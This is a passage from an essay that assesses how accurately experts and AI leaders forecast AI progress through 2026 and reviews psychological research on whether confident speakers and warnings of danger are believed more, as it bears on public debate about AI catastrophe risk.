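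The researchers' answers were inconsistent. Portfolio reports that, in the same survey, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. The median date for solving a maths problem of a kind that people have already solved was twelve years later, though a machine that does every task better than people should already be able to solve it. When the survey asked about automating every occupation, the median was 2098. Most respondents probably had no worked-out view of how AI would develop and guessed separately on each question.

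Specialists did better than that, but they still underestimated progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first full report on LEAP, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86, and calls his own estimate "woefully off". He had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new. Some time after the 2025 Olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt thought AI might resolve "mildly interesting conjectures" within a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw more, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast pure fantasy.

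### Forecasts that came too early

People who run AI companies have more often expected progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent public predictions, using two AI models to check its verdicts. Four of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026 had failed. The failures included predictions by Elon Musk that an AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. The only correct prediction was of the Olympiad gold medal, on which Yudkowsky had bet against the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

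Five predictions that a website chose because they were attention-grabbing are weak evidence of how often company leaders are wrong. Pass-or-fail grading also treats a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that never comes true. Todd, who is more lenient, finds that a listener who took "in six months" from these leaders to mean "in six to eighteen months" would have done pretty well.

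The fourth failed forecast came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who later became known for warning about AI. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do the job better within five years. But the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and hospitals still had too few. AI Forecast Ledger graded his forecast on jobs, but a program may read scans well and still leave radiologists with plenty to do. The headcount is therefore clearer evidence against his career advice than against his claim about the technology. It is risky to infer what will happen in the world from what a machine can do, including when forecasting catastrophe.

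Some forecasts that looked badly wrong in 2025 look better now. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI improves faster and faster and soon takes over AI research. That August, METR measured an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that the scenario's curve for this measure reached four hours by the end of the year, and could not see how any model would get there in time. By autumn 2026, according to Todd, events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September, while the scenario had given the largest AI company $38 billion. Overall, the scenario was too fast, but it was closer than most of the panel.

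The writer Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks still mislead forecasters like these. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used OpenAI's data on the tasks its staff actually give to AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI completed at 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would have predicted. Real work is messier than a test, and benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark. Those are also the tasks that developers can most easily train AI to do.

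*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026, adding longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evidence that forecasts were too slow comes mostly from tasks that a computer can check. Nobody has comparable scores for forecasts of AI's judgement, which may matter more for whether AI could take power from people.

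Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or overall employment by now. Anyone who had raised their economic forecasts in step with AI's benchmark scores would have overestimated the effect.

The Forecasting Research Institute at first misreported one of the panel's much-quoted results. The first round described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and the institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But the experts had been asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick each scenario as the best match. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%, so the answer isn't a probability. The institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after a critic who writes as titotal explained the mistake.

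Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an expert eight hours. Someone who expected almost no progress had no suitable option, which may have made the panel seem to expect faster progress than it did. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers anyone who expects less progress than the slow scenario. Neither flaw affects the forecasts for FrontierMath or time horizons, where panellists predicted a number that others could later measure.

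### Why so many forecasts were slow

One possible cause is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it multiplies by a constant factor. In the original experiments, reported in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people exponentially growing series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to continue the series by intuition. Often, two thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. The error was larger for faster-growing series, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities helped.

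Suppose an AI's time horizon was 0.75 hours four months ago and is 1.5 hours today. Someone who sees a doubling every four months will predict 3 hours after another four months and 6 hours after eight. Someone who sees an extra 0.75 hours every four months will predict 2.25 hours and then 3. Both descriptions fit the past data, but the forecasts differ by a factor of two after eight months, and after two years they are 96 hours and 6 hours.

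The LEAP panel faced nearly this problem in April 2026, with a horizon of 1.5 hours and about eight months to go, and its three medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours. Those medians look like straight-line extrapolation, but forecasters who understood exponential growth could have given the same answer if they expected the older, slower trend to return. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. From 20 April to the end of the year is 255 days. If the horizon doubles every 210 days, 1.5 hours becomes 3.5 hours, which was the superforecasters' median. At the 2025 pace, it becomes 5.6 hours.

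Todd says this expectation explains many of his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the two trends. That was reasonable with about a year of data, and in many fields sudden spurts do fade. Events in 2025 seemed to confirm his expectation. Greenblatt had thought there were fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours at 50% success by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* says people in the industry had hoped that training on maths and code would make models better at messier work, but lost confidence over the year as this didn't happen.

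Forecasts that explicitly model exponential growth can also be too slow. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* projected how fast the computing power for training AI would grow, and compared it with estimates of how much AGI would need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom and the importance of computing power, but judges her central date for AGI, in the 2050s, about twenty years too late. AGI hasn't arrived, so that judgment compares her forecast with newer ones. A poor intuition for exponential growth can't explain the difference, because Cotra based her forecast on projected growth rates.

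Benchmark scores also mislead forecasters, because a steadily improving system's score usually follows an S-shaped curve. The score rises slowly while nearly every problem is too hard, climbs steeply through the middle, and flattens near the top. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects only two more will predict progress that is far too slow.

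Allowing for the curve would hardly have reduced the panel's error. One way to allow for it is to use odds, the number of problems solved for each one failed. OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% on FrontierMath at the end of 2024, which is odds of 0.32, and the best score a year later was 40.7%, or odds of 0.69. If the odds had grown by the same factor in 2026, the score would have reached about 60%, compared with 57% if it had risen by the same number of points. The actual score was 94% by September. Allowing for the curve matters much more when scores start near zero.

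Forecasters can also overcorrect. Some of AI Digest's forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they thought it had entered the steep part of its curve and would soon be close to its ceiling. Extrapolating METR's time horizon carries a similar risk. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extrapolated the early growth would have been relying on these easier gains.

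A last explanation is that progress itself sped up, so forecasts that merely extended the existing trend were too slow. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Both METR's team and Greenblatt follow AI full time and worry about it. However, the estimate depends on unreleased models, and anyone who looks only at public ones can still argue that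 the pace hasn't changed much apart from one jump.

In AI Impacts' surveys, the median forecast for when machines will outdo people at every task has also moved earlier each time, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. A forecaster who already takes all the evidence into account should be about as likely to push the date back as to bring it forward. Three moves are too few to prove a bias, and the group of researchers who answered changed between surveys, but the pattern is what one would expect if researchers were updating their forecasts too slowly.

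### From fast progress to danger

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' accuracy in the tournament and their estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If people who underestimate AI's progress also underestimated its danger, the most accurate forecasters should have been the most worried. Similarly, in AI Digest's survey, forecasters who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as those who expected it later.

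Forecasting skill may still matter for judging the danger, even though the correlation is zero. Forecasters could score well on many of the settled questions by expecting nothing to happen or a slow trend to continue, so those questions are a poor test of judgement about an upheaval. The questions that settle in 2030 may distinguish skilled forecasters from lucky ones more clearly. For now, nobody can infer from a person's record of accurate AI forecasts that their estimate of the risk of catastrophe is too low or too high.

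The speed of progress also doesn't settle how dangerous AI is. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky compared Anthropic's announcement to a private company revealing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes him, but suggests that the skill behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as maths and coding. If so, AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

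The LEAP panellists now expect AI to have a larger impact, but they have not become pessimists. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology as important as electricity. In the spring round, 70% of them expected AI's effect on the United States over twenty years to be positive. Whether they should also have become more worried about catastrophe depends on why they thought it unlikely. If it was because powerful AI seemed generations away, much of that reason is gone. But a maths benchmark doesn't test another possible reason, that people would be able to control powerful AI when it came.

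## Does sounding certain make a speaker more believable?

Most people can't work out for themselves whether humans could control a very powerful AI, so they have to decide whom to believe. One of the first things they notice about a speaker is how sure he sounds. If sounding confident earns belief by itself, people who dismiss AI catastrophe could win over an audience without good reasons. Psychologists have tested whether confidence has this effect, using stock tips, eyewitnesses and photographs of strangers. None of the experiments below was about AI, so their relevance depends on how closely the AI debate resembles them.

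### Two hypotheses

Price and Stone (2004) found in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* that college students used the confidence heuristic, taking confidence as a sign of knowledge, when they compared two fictional financial advisers. Both advisers gave probabilities that various stocks would rise, but one was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought he knew more and had been right more often.

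The overconfident adviser had not been more accurate. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out that both advisers predicted the same direction for each stock, and that the overconfident one just added 15 percentage points. Suppose many stocks each have a 65% chance of rising, and one adviser says 65% for each while the other says 80%. The adviser who says 80% is closer whenever a stock rises, which happens 65% of the time, but his average Brier score is worse, at 0.25 against 0.23. A student who only noticed who came closer each time would pick the worse forecaster.

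Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) proposed a different account, the calibration hypothesis, in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*. In two experiments with college students, they showed that an error could damage a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant witness's. They concluded that listeners care whether a speaker's confidence fits what he knows, so bluffing hurts his credibility once they catch a mistake.

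Both hypotheses predict that the confident speaker will be more persuasive before any mistake comes to light. The confidence heuristic predicts that he will keep this advantage after a mistake is exposed, while the calibration hypothesis predicts that he will end up worse off than if he had admitted his doubts.

### When listeners can check, and when they can't

Sah and colleagues ran two experiments to test when each hypothesis holds. In the first, 184 people, nearly all of them students, guessed the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs by assigning probabilities to fourteen ten-pound bands. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body, then named one band and said how confident he was, and the participants could revise their guesses. Accurate guesses earned tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

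Each participant got one of four advisers at random. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average, and hesitant ones 30% sure. For the first five photographs, accurate advisers always named the right band, while inaccurate ones were always two to four bands off, and participants learned the true weight after each photograph. For the last five, the advice was always right, but the researchers hid both the adviser's confidence and the true weight to test whether the adviser's influence lasted.

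The researchers measured credibility by asking participants questions such as whether the adviser was competent and whether they trusted him. They measured influence by how far participants moved their estimates towards the adviser's. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds, heard 170 and settled on 165 had moved three quarters of the way.

The credibility ratings fitted the calibration hypothesis. Participants rated accurate advisers as more credible when they were confident (4.00) than when they were hesitant (3.67), but rated inaccurate advisers as less credible when they were confident (2.23 against 2.84). Advisers' influence depended on their accuracy. Participants moved 84% of the way towards accurate advisers and 54% of the way towards inaccurate ones, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference.

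The second experiment had 377 participants and used five photographs. This time, after each photograph, some participants learned whether the adviser had been right, some never found out, and some could buy the answer for one lottery ticket (a perfect guess earned two). The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice, on average.

| Feedback about the adviser | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
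|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For one lottery ticket | 77% | 54% |

When feedback was free, the difference between the two columns could easily be due to chance, and accurate advisers again had much more influence than inaccurate ones. When feedback was missing or cost something, confident advisers had more influence whether they were right or wrong.

Accuracy unsurprisingly made no difference when participants got no feedback, since they had almost no way of judging it. Of the participants who could pay for feedback, only 44% ever did. Out of five chances, those with a hesitant adviser bought it 1.58 times on average, compared with 0.63 times for those with a confident adviser, even though confident advisers could do the most damage by being wrong.

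Participants who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser and 42% of the way towards a hesitant one. Those who bought it at least once moved 67% and 68% of the way. Feedback may not have caused this difference, because participants chose whether to buy it, and those who did may already have been less swayed by confidence.

People also seem to underestimate how much confidence sways them. When feedback cost a ticket, participants didn't rate confident advisers as significantly more credible than hesitant ones, but they moved further towards the confident advisers' advice. Asking people in a survey whether they trust speakers who sound certain could therefore miss most of the effect.

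If most advisers mean what they say, it makes sense to give more weight to someone who claims to be 95% sure than to someone who claims to be 30% sure. These participants went wrong only because the experimenters had made confidence useless as a guide to accuracy and had not warned them. They also read advice from a single adviser on a subject they had no strong feelings about, whereas people following a public argument hear rival speakers and often have a favourite before anyone speaks.

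Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons why Price and Stone's students kept preferring the overconfident adviser even after seeing how the stocks did. The students had no financial stake in accuracy and made no forecasts of their own, so they may not have paid much attention to the results. The gap between their advisers was also much smaller than the gap between 95% and 30%, and a speaker who exaggerates only slightly may gain credibility without anyone noticing the overconfidence.

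### Confidence among people who want the same thing

Thomas and McFadyen introduced the confidence heuristic in 1995 as a game-theoretic explanation of how people with common interests pool what they know (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018, *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*). If two friends are choosing a restaurant and only one has heard anything about the options, she will probably speak more confidently, and her friend does well to go along with her even if she never explains why. This works because people usually express more confidence when they know more, and because neither friend gains by misleading the other. The heuristic should fail with a used-car dealer, who profits if the customer believes him.

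Pulford and colleagues tested whether knowing more makes people more confident, and whether that confidence makes them more persuasive. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to identify a suspect among nine photographs. Each student had a computer-made likeness of the suspect that the other couldn't see. On most trials, one student's likeness was good and the other's was nearly useless. In a pilot study, people working alone had picked the right face 73% of the time with a good likeness and 7% with a poor one. The students could talk before choosing, and their pay depended on both partners' choices.

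The students with better evidence tended to be more confident and to persuade their partners. The effect was much larger in a second experiment, which used geometric shapes instead of faces. In a third experiment, the effect was about as strong over instant messaging as face to face, so it seems to depend more on what people say than on their tone or expression. Students with good evidence also tended to suggest an answer first, and speaking first may itself be persuasive.

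So listeners have a good reason for the habit. Among honest partners, following the more confident person usually leads to a better decision.

### What a confident manner is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a listener should learn from a speaker's confidence. Imagine 200 speakers, half of them informed about the subject and half not. Suppose 80% of the informed and 30% of the uninformed sound certain. Then 110 speakers sound certain, and 80 of those are informed:

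P(informed | sounds certain) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

If a speaker sounds certain, a listener who knows nothing else about him should therefore raise her estimate of the chance that he is informed from 50% to 73%. If he sounds hesitant, she should lower it to 22%, because only 20 of the 90 hesitant speakers are informed.

The same arithmetic can produce the pattern that Tenney and colleagues found. Suppose informed speakers are wrong 10% of the time when they sound certain and 40% of the time when they hesitate, while uninformed speakers are wrong half the time however they sound. After one visible error, the chance that a certain speaker is informed drops from 73% to 35%, while the chance for a hesitant speaker drops from 22% to 19%. After two errors the figures are 10% and 15%, so the hesitant speaker is now more likely to be informed. A sensible listener would therefore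 trust confident speakers more at first but less after repeated errors, so the two hypotheses may describe the same way of reasoning, with and without feedback.

Now suppose that uninformed speakers learn that certainty persuades, and 70% of them sound certain instead of 30%. There are then 150 speakers who sound certain, and still only 80 of them are informed:

P(informed | sounds certain) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.53

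Sounding certain is now almost no evidence that a speaker is informed. A listener who hasn't noticed the change will still trust speakers who sound certain as if 73% of them were informed. She will also underestimate hesitant speakers, 40% of whom are now informed.

### Why advisers overstate

Speakers exaggerate their confidence when they can gain from it. In *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, Van Zant (2021) asked 216 online workers to predict whether stocks would end up above or below a given price. Some made their predictions privately. Others acted as advisers and told a partner how confident they were, and the partner could then pay to see the prediction. Advisers received a ticket in a $50 raffle each time their partner paid.

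The partner was really an algorithm, which Van Zant had modelled on the choices of real clients. After the first round, every extra percentage point of confidence that an adviser put on a wrong prediction lowered his odds of winning the next job by 5%, and confidence in a right prediction didn't improve them. Advisers would have done better to be modest, but they didn't learn this in ten rounds. They remained more overconfident than the people who worked in private, although the difference was fairly small. There was also some sign that private forecasters, unlike advisers, became more modest after an error.

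In later experiments, Van Zant asked the same people how confident they were, both in public and in private. They claimed more confidence in public, which suggests that they knew they were exaggerating. They did this only when they expected others to judge their competence and stood to gain by looking competent. When Van Zant removed the reward for winning clients, the exaggeration disappeared.

He also surveyed 94 people who give advice for a living, in fields such as law, finance and sales. Each described one occasion when convincing a client or colleague of their expertise mattered to their job or income, and another when it didn't. When it mattered, 37% said they had conveyed more confidence than they knew was justified, compared with 16% when it didn't. Van Zant rewarded honest answers with donations to charity, but both shares are probably still low because people don't like to admit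 exaggerating their confidence.

These results weaken the hopeful side of the calibration hypothesis. Even if listeners punish overconfidence, speakers may not notice, because the punishment is irregular and hard to separate from everything else that affects a client's choice. In most professions it also comes months or years later. Van Zant doesn't conclude that listeners should ignore confidence, because it still tends to go with accuracy and expertise.

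### Experts in the limelight

Before the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years scoring political forecasts. In The Jerusalem Post's *The Problem with Punditry*, he describes collecting thousands of predictions from hundreds of experts about the fates of dozens of countries. He told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that when these experts were 90% confident something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

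Experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues, according to a finding from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that Menand quotes in his New Yorker review, *Everybody's an Expert*. Tetlock also reports that experts who habitually weighed one side against the other were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). The correlation with being in the limelight is modest, accounting for only about 8% of the variation. Tetlock thinks the cause runs both ways, with journalists and self-assured people seeking each other out.

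If producers picked guests only for sounding certain, the guests would be as well informed as other certain speakers, and in the example above 73% of them would be informed. But the audience wouldn't hear informed people who hesitate, and uninformed people would have a new reason to sound certain. Tetlock's evidence is more damaging, because he found that the confident pundits the media prefer are, on average, clearly worse forecasters than the dull ones who see both sides.

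Sounding certain can be a sign that a speaker is uninformed when a question is so hard that knowing more about it makes people less sure. Suppose half the speakers are informed, and 30% of the informed speakers and 60% of the uninformed ones sound certain. Then only a third of the certain speakers are informed, compared with 64% of the hesitant ones, so a listener should trust the certain speakers less. Long-range political forecasting may be one such field.

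Whether confidence makes a forecaster seem expert depends partly on the listener. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people a test of cognitive reflection, which measures how readily they question an answer that springs to mind. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless there were clues that a forecaster could be sure in that situation. Advisers also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even if it was lower on average. Perhaps listeners thought that someone who is sometimes unsure must be paying attention to the evidence.

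### Doubt about a number and vagueness about a conclusion

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) provides the best evidence against a general preference for certainty. In 12 studies, 17,615 participants predicted sports results, COVID-19 deaths or other people's preferences. They then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, for example that two American football teams would score 45 points between them. Others also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's, and earned money if it was accurate.

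In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, and in seven of them the difference was statistically significant. The difference was usually small, about three percentage points. In one large study of football forecasts, people chose the model's guess over their own 33.1% of the time with an interval and 30.4% without. Intervals had about the same effect whether or not participants had seen the adviser's past results, and a 95% interval worked as well as a narrower 75% one.

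The appeal of humility is only part of the explanation, because an interval also shows people when their own guess is far out. In the COVID-19 study, people whose first guess lay outside the interval moved 56% of the way towards the model's forecast when they could see the interval, and 49% when they couldn't. People whose guess lay inside it moved less when they saw it, 37% compared with 43%, presumably because it reassured them that their guess was reasonable. Trust seems to have played a part as well, since participants in the study about preferences rated the same best guess as more accurate when it came with an interval.

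These results don't contradict those of Sah and colleagues. Their hesitant adviser gave himself a 30% chance of being right, so he was telling people he was probably wrong. Gaertig and Simmons's advisers made a definite best guess and said how far off it might be. A speaker can express doubt about a number and still commit to a conclusion. These studies didn't test vagueness about the conclusion itself.

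Tetlock gives an example in which sounding certain is hard to separate from stating a clear conclusion. A television producer can invite an expert who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia, or one who lists the forces for and against and says the outcome is very unclear. The cautious expert does conclude that things will probably stay as they are, but he buries this in qualifications. If the producer passes him over, it may be because he seems to have nothing to say rather than because he admits doubt.

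Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5%, with a reasonable range of 1% to 20%, has also given a clear answer. Gaertig and Simmons's experiments offer some reason to hope that giving the range won't make her less credible. They don't settle the question, because they tested ranges around numbers of points and deaths, which people can later count. A probability already expresses uncertainty, so listeners may take a range around it as a sign of further doubt. The participants were also all Americans recruited online, and they got no feedback on their choices.

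### When feedback may never come

People who hear estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are in much the same position as Sah and colleagues' participants who got no feedback, because a single unprecedented event can't show whose estimate was right. Nobody will catch a confident speaker in a plain error, so the speaker may never lose credibility in the way the calibration hypothesis predicts.

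Listeners can check forecasts of AI progress against what happened, but they have to look up the results, which reveal little about the danger. They could look up how Geoffrey Hinton's advice about radiologists turned out, or whether Gary Marcus was right to dismiss Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics. In the weight-guessing experiment, most people didn't check the answer even when doing so took one click and meant giving up one lottery ticket, and they checked confident advisers least.

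The confidence heuristic helps a speaker who is certain that AI will kill everyone just as much as one who is certain that it won't. Tetlock includes both "doomster" and "boomster" pundits among the experts with one big idea whose enthusiasm attracts the media. The heuristic can therefore explain why people believe extreme views of either kind more than they should, but it can't by itself explain a tilt towards complacency. That would require dismissers to sound certain more often than people who warn of the risk, or audiences to believe confident reassurance more readily than equally confident alarm.

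People who dismiss AI risk may well sound certain more often. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% both think it unlikely, much as Price and Stone's two advisers agreed on which way each stock would go. The person who says 0.1% sounds surer, and every year without a catastrophe makes her look like the better forecaster. Many worried researchers would be at this disadvantage if they gave their estimates in public. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, about half of those who put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more put it below 25%.

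Any such advantage hasn't been enough to reassure the American public. Most Americans told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Confident dismissals may have worked better on politicians, investors or other researchers, but none of these experiments tested them on those groups.

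## Are people who reassure believed more than people who warn?

A confident manner can help either side, so the charge of complacency would be stronger if audiences also found reassurance easier to believe than alarm. Psychologists have mostly found the opposite for everyday dangers, but their results may not carry over to a disaster nobody has ever seen.

### Why bad news is easier to believe

Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, tested whether people believe a statement more readily when it warns of a hazard. They chose ten facts that could be worded as a hazard or as a benefit, just as one can say that 10% of people who take up an activity get hurt or that 90% enjoy it unharmed. They recruited 202 Americans through online classified ads, told them the statements came from the news media, and asked them to rate how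 likely each was to be true, from 1 to 7. Each person saw only one version of each fact. The average rating was 4.74 for statements worded as hazards and 4.34 for those worded as benefits.

Fessler and colleagues explain the gap by comparing people to smoke detectors. A false alarm is a nuisance and a missed fire can kill, so a good detector errs towards false alarms. If ignoring a true warning does 100 times as much harm as taking a needless precaution, it makes sense to heed any warning with more than a 1% chance of being true. By this logic, people should heed warnings of extinction more readily than any others. But the logic concerns whether to act on a warning, and a person can fit a smoke alarm without believing that her house will burn down. It also assumes that the precaution does little harm, which people who oppose slowing AI development would deny.

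A second study found that the bias toward believing warnings was strongest among people who see the world as dangerous. Fessler and colleagues also found that hazards outnumbered benefits in collections of urban legends and supernatural beliefs, which gives little reason to think the bias makes people's beliefs more accurate.

The psychologist Benjamin Hilbig (2009) had already found that people judge negative information to be truer than positive information. He ran two online surveys and a questionnaire, according to Pacific Standard's *Sad But True*. In this kind of experiment, people are more likely to accept that 5% of heart attacks are lethal than that 95% are not, though the two statements mean the same thing.

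Later work complicates the finding. The five studies in *Negative or Negated, Thus True?* separated bad content from grammatical negation (words such as "not") and found that negation was the more reliable cause. If so, the effect might even make dismissals more believable, since "AI will not destroy humanity" is a negated sentence about a good outcome. *Negative Is True Here and Now* (2020) tested whether the bias depends on how remote the subject feels, and the rest of its title, "But Not So Much There and Then", suggests that it does. Many people think of AI catastrophe as remote, so the bias may be weaker for warnings about it.

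Giving a warning can also make a person seem more competent. In *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, Boyer and Parren (2015) showed Americans pairs of nearly identical product descriptions, only one of which mentioned a danger, and asked which writer was more competent. In the first study, 73% chose the writer who warned that leeches on an Amazon trek could cause burns, and 22% chose the one who mentioned colourful birds. The split was 69% to 26% for a computer program that might damage a hard disk. It was only 56% to 41% for a stew that would turn bitter, a gap that could arise by chance about one time in ten if people had no preference.

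Boyer and Parren then replaced the neutral sentence with an unpleasant but harmless one, for example that the program had a complicated manual. People still preferred the writer who mentioned a danger, so they weren't just favoring negative information. In another study, participants found the writer who mentioned a danger more competent but less pleasant. The advantage disappeared when people rated the usefulness of one description before seeing another. The description with the danger scored 5.4 out of 7, and the one without it scored 5.5.

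However, these rivals only failed to mention a danger and didn't deny it. A reader who has learned about the leeches may well think them careless. Someone who dismisses AI catastrophe contradicts a warning that the audience has often already heard. Fessler and colleagues cite earlier research closer to this situation, in which people more readily believed reports that a product was dangerous than reports that it was safe. All of this work concerned ordinary risks. Boyer and Parren guess that warning of graver threats would make a speaker seem at least as competent, provided that listeners think the threat is real, but people disagree about whether the threat of AI catastrophe is real.

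### Optimism, scale and false alarms

Other findings suggest that people may resist warnings of an unprecedented disaster. One is unrealistic optimism, the belief that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to others. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates'. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones.

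Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that accurate people could produce this pattern. Suppose that 10 people in a group of 100 each have a 41% chance of getting a disease and the other 90 each have a 1% chance. The average risk is 5%, so 90 people can truthfully say that they are safer than average. The other 10 are far above average, but they can't say how far on a scale that runs only from "much less likely" to "much more likely". The group's average answer therefore looks optimistic.

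Tali Sharot and colleagues asked participants to estimate their own chances of various misfortunes, rather than compare themselves with other people. They then told participants how common each misfortune was and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the news was better than they had expected. Harris, Hahn and others replied that this method could also make unbiased people look biased, and Sharot's group maintains that the effect remains under better controls.

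Even if people do expect to be luckier than their neighbours, that bias explains little about how they judge the risk of extinction, since extinction would kill everyone. People may still be too hopeful about humanity as a whole, but comparing students with their classmates can't show that.

Insensitivity to scale is better established. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. People offered an average of $80 when told that 2,000 birds died each year, $78 when told 20,000, and $88 when told 200,000.

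People may be similarly insensitive to the size of AI risks. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, asked Americans how significant various outcomes of AI would be if they occurred. On a ten-point scale, people rated existential risks about the same as immediate harms and benefits. The short scale may have caused some of this, because someone who gives misinformation a 9 has almost no room to rate extinction as worse. Insensitivity to the size of a risk also gives people no reason to disbelieve a warning. It is more likely to produce complacency in which people accept the danger but do little about it.

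False alarms do more direct damage to trust. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where a larger share of past warnings had been false, tornadoes killed and injured more people, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Simmons and Sutter didn't observe whether people ignored the warnings, but that is the natural explanation. Tornado warnings prove true or false within the hour. Most warnings about AI have no deadline, so they can't fail as clearly, but people may still lose patience with them.

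### Does AI catastrophe sound absurd?

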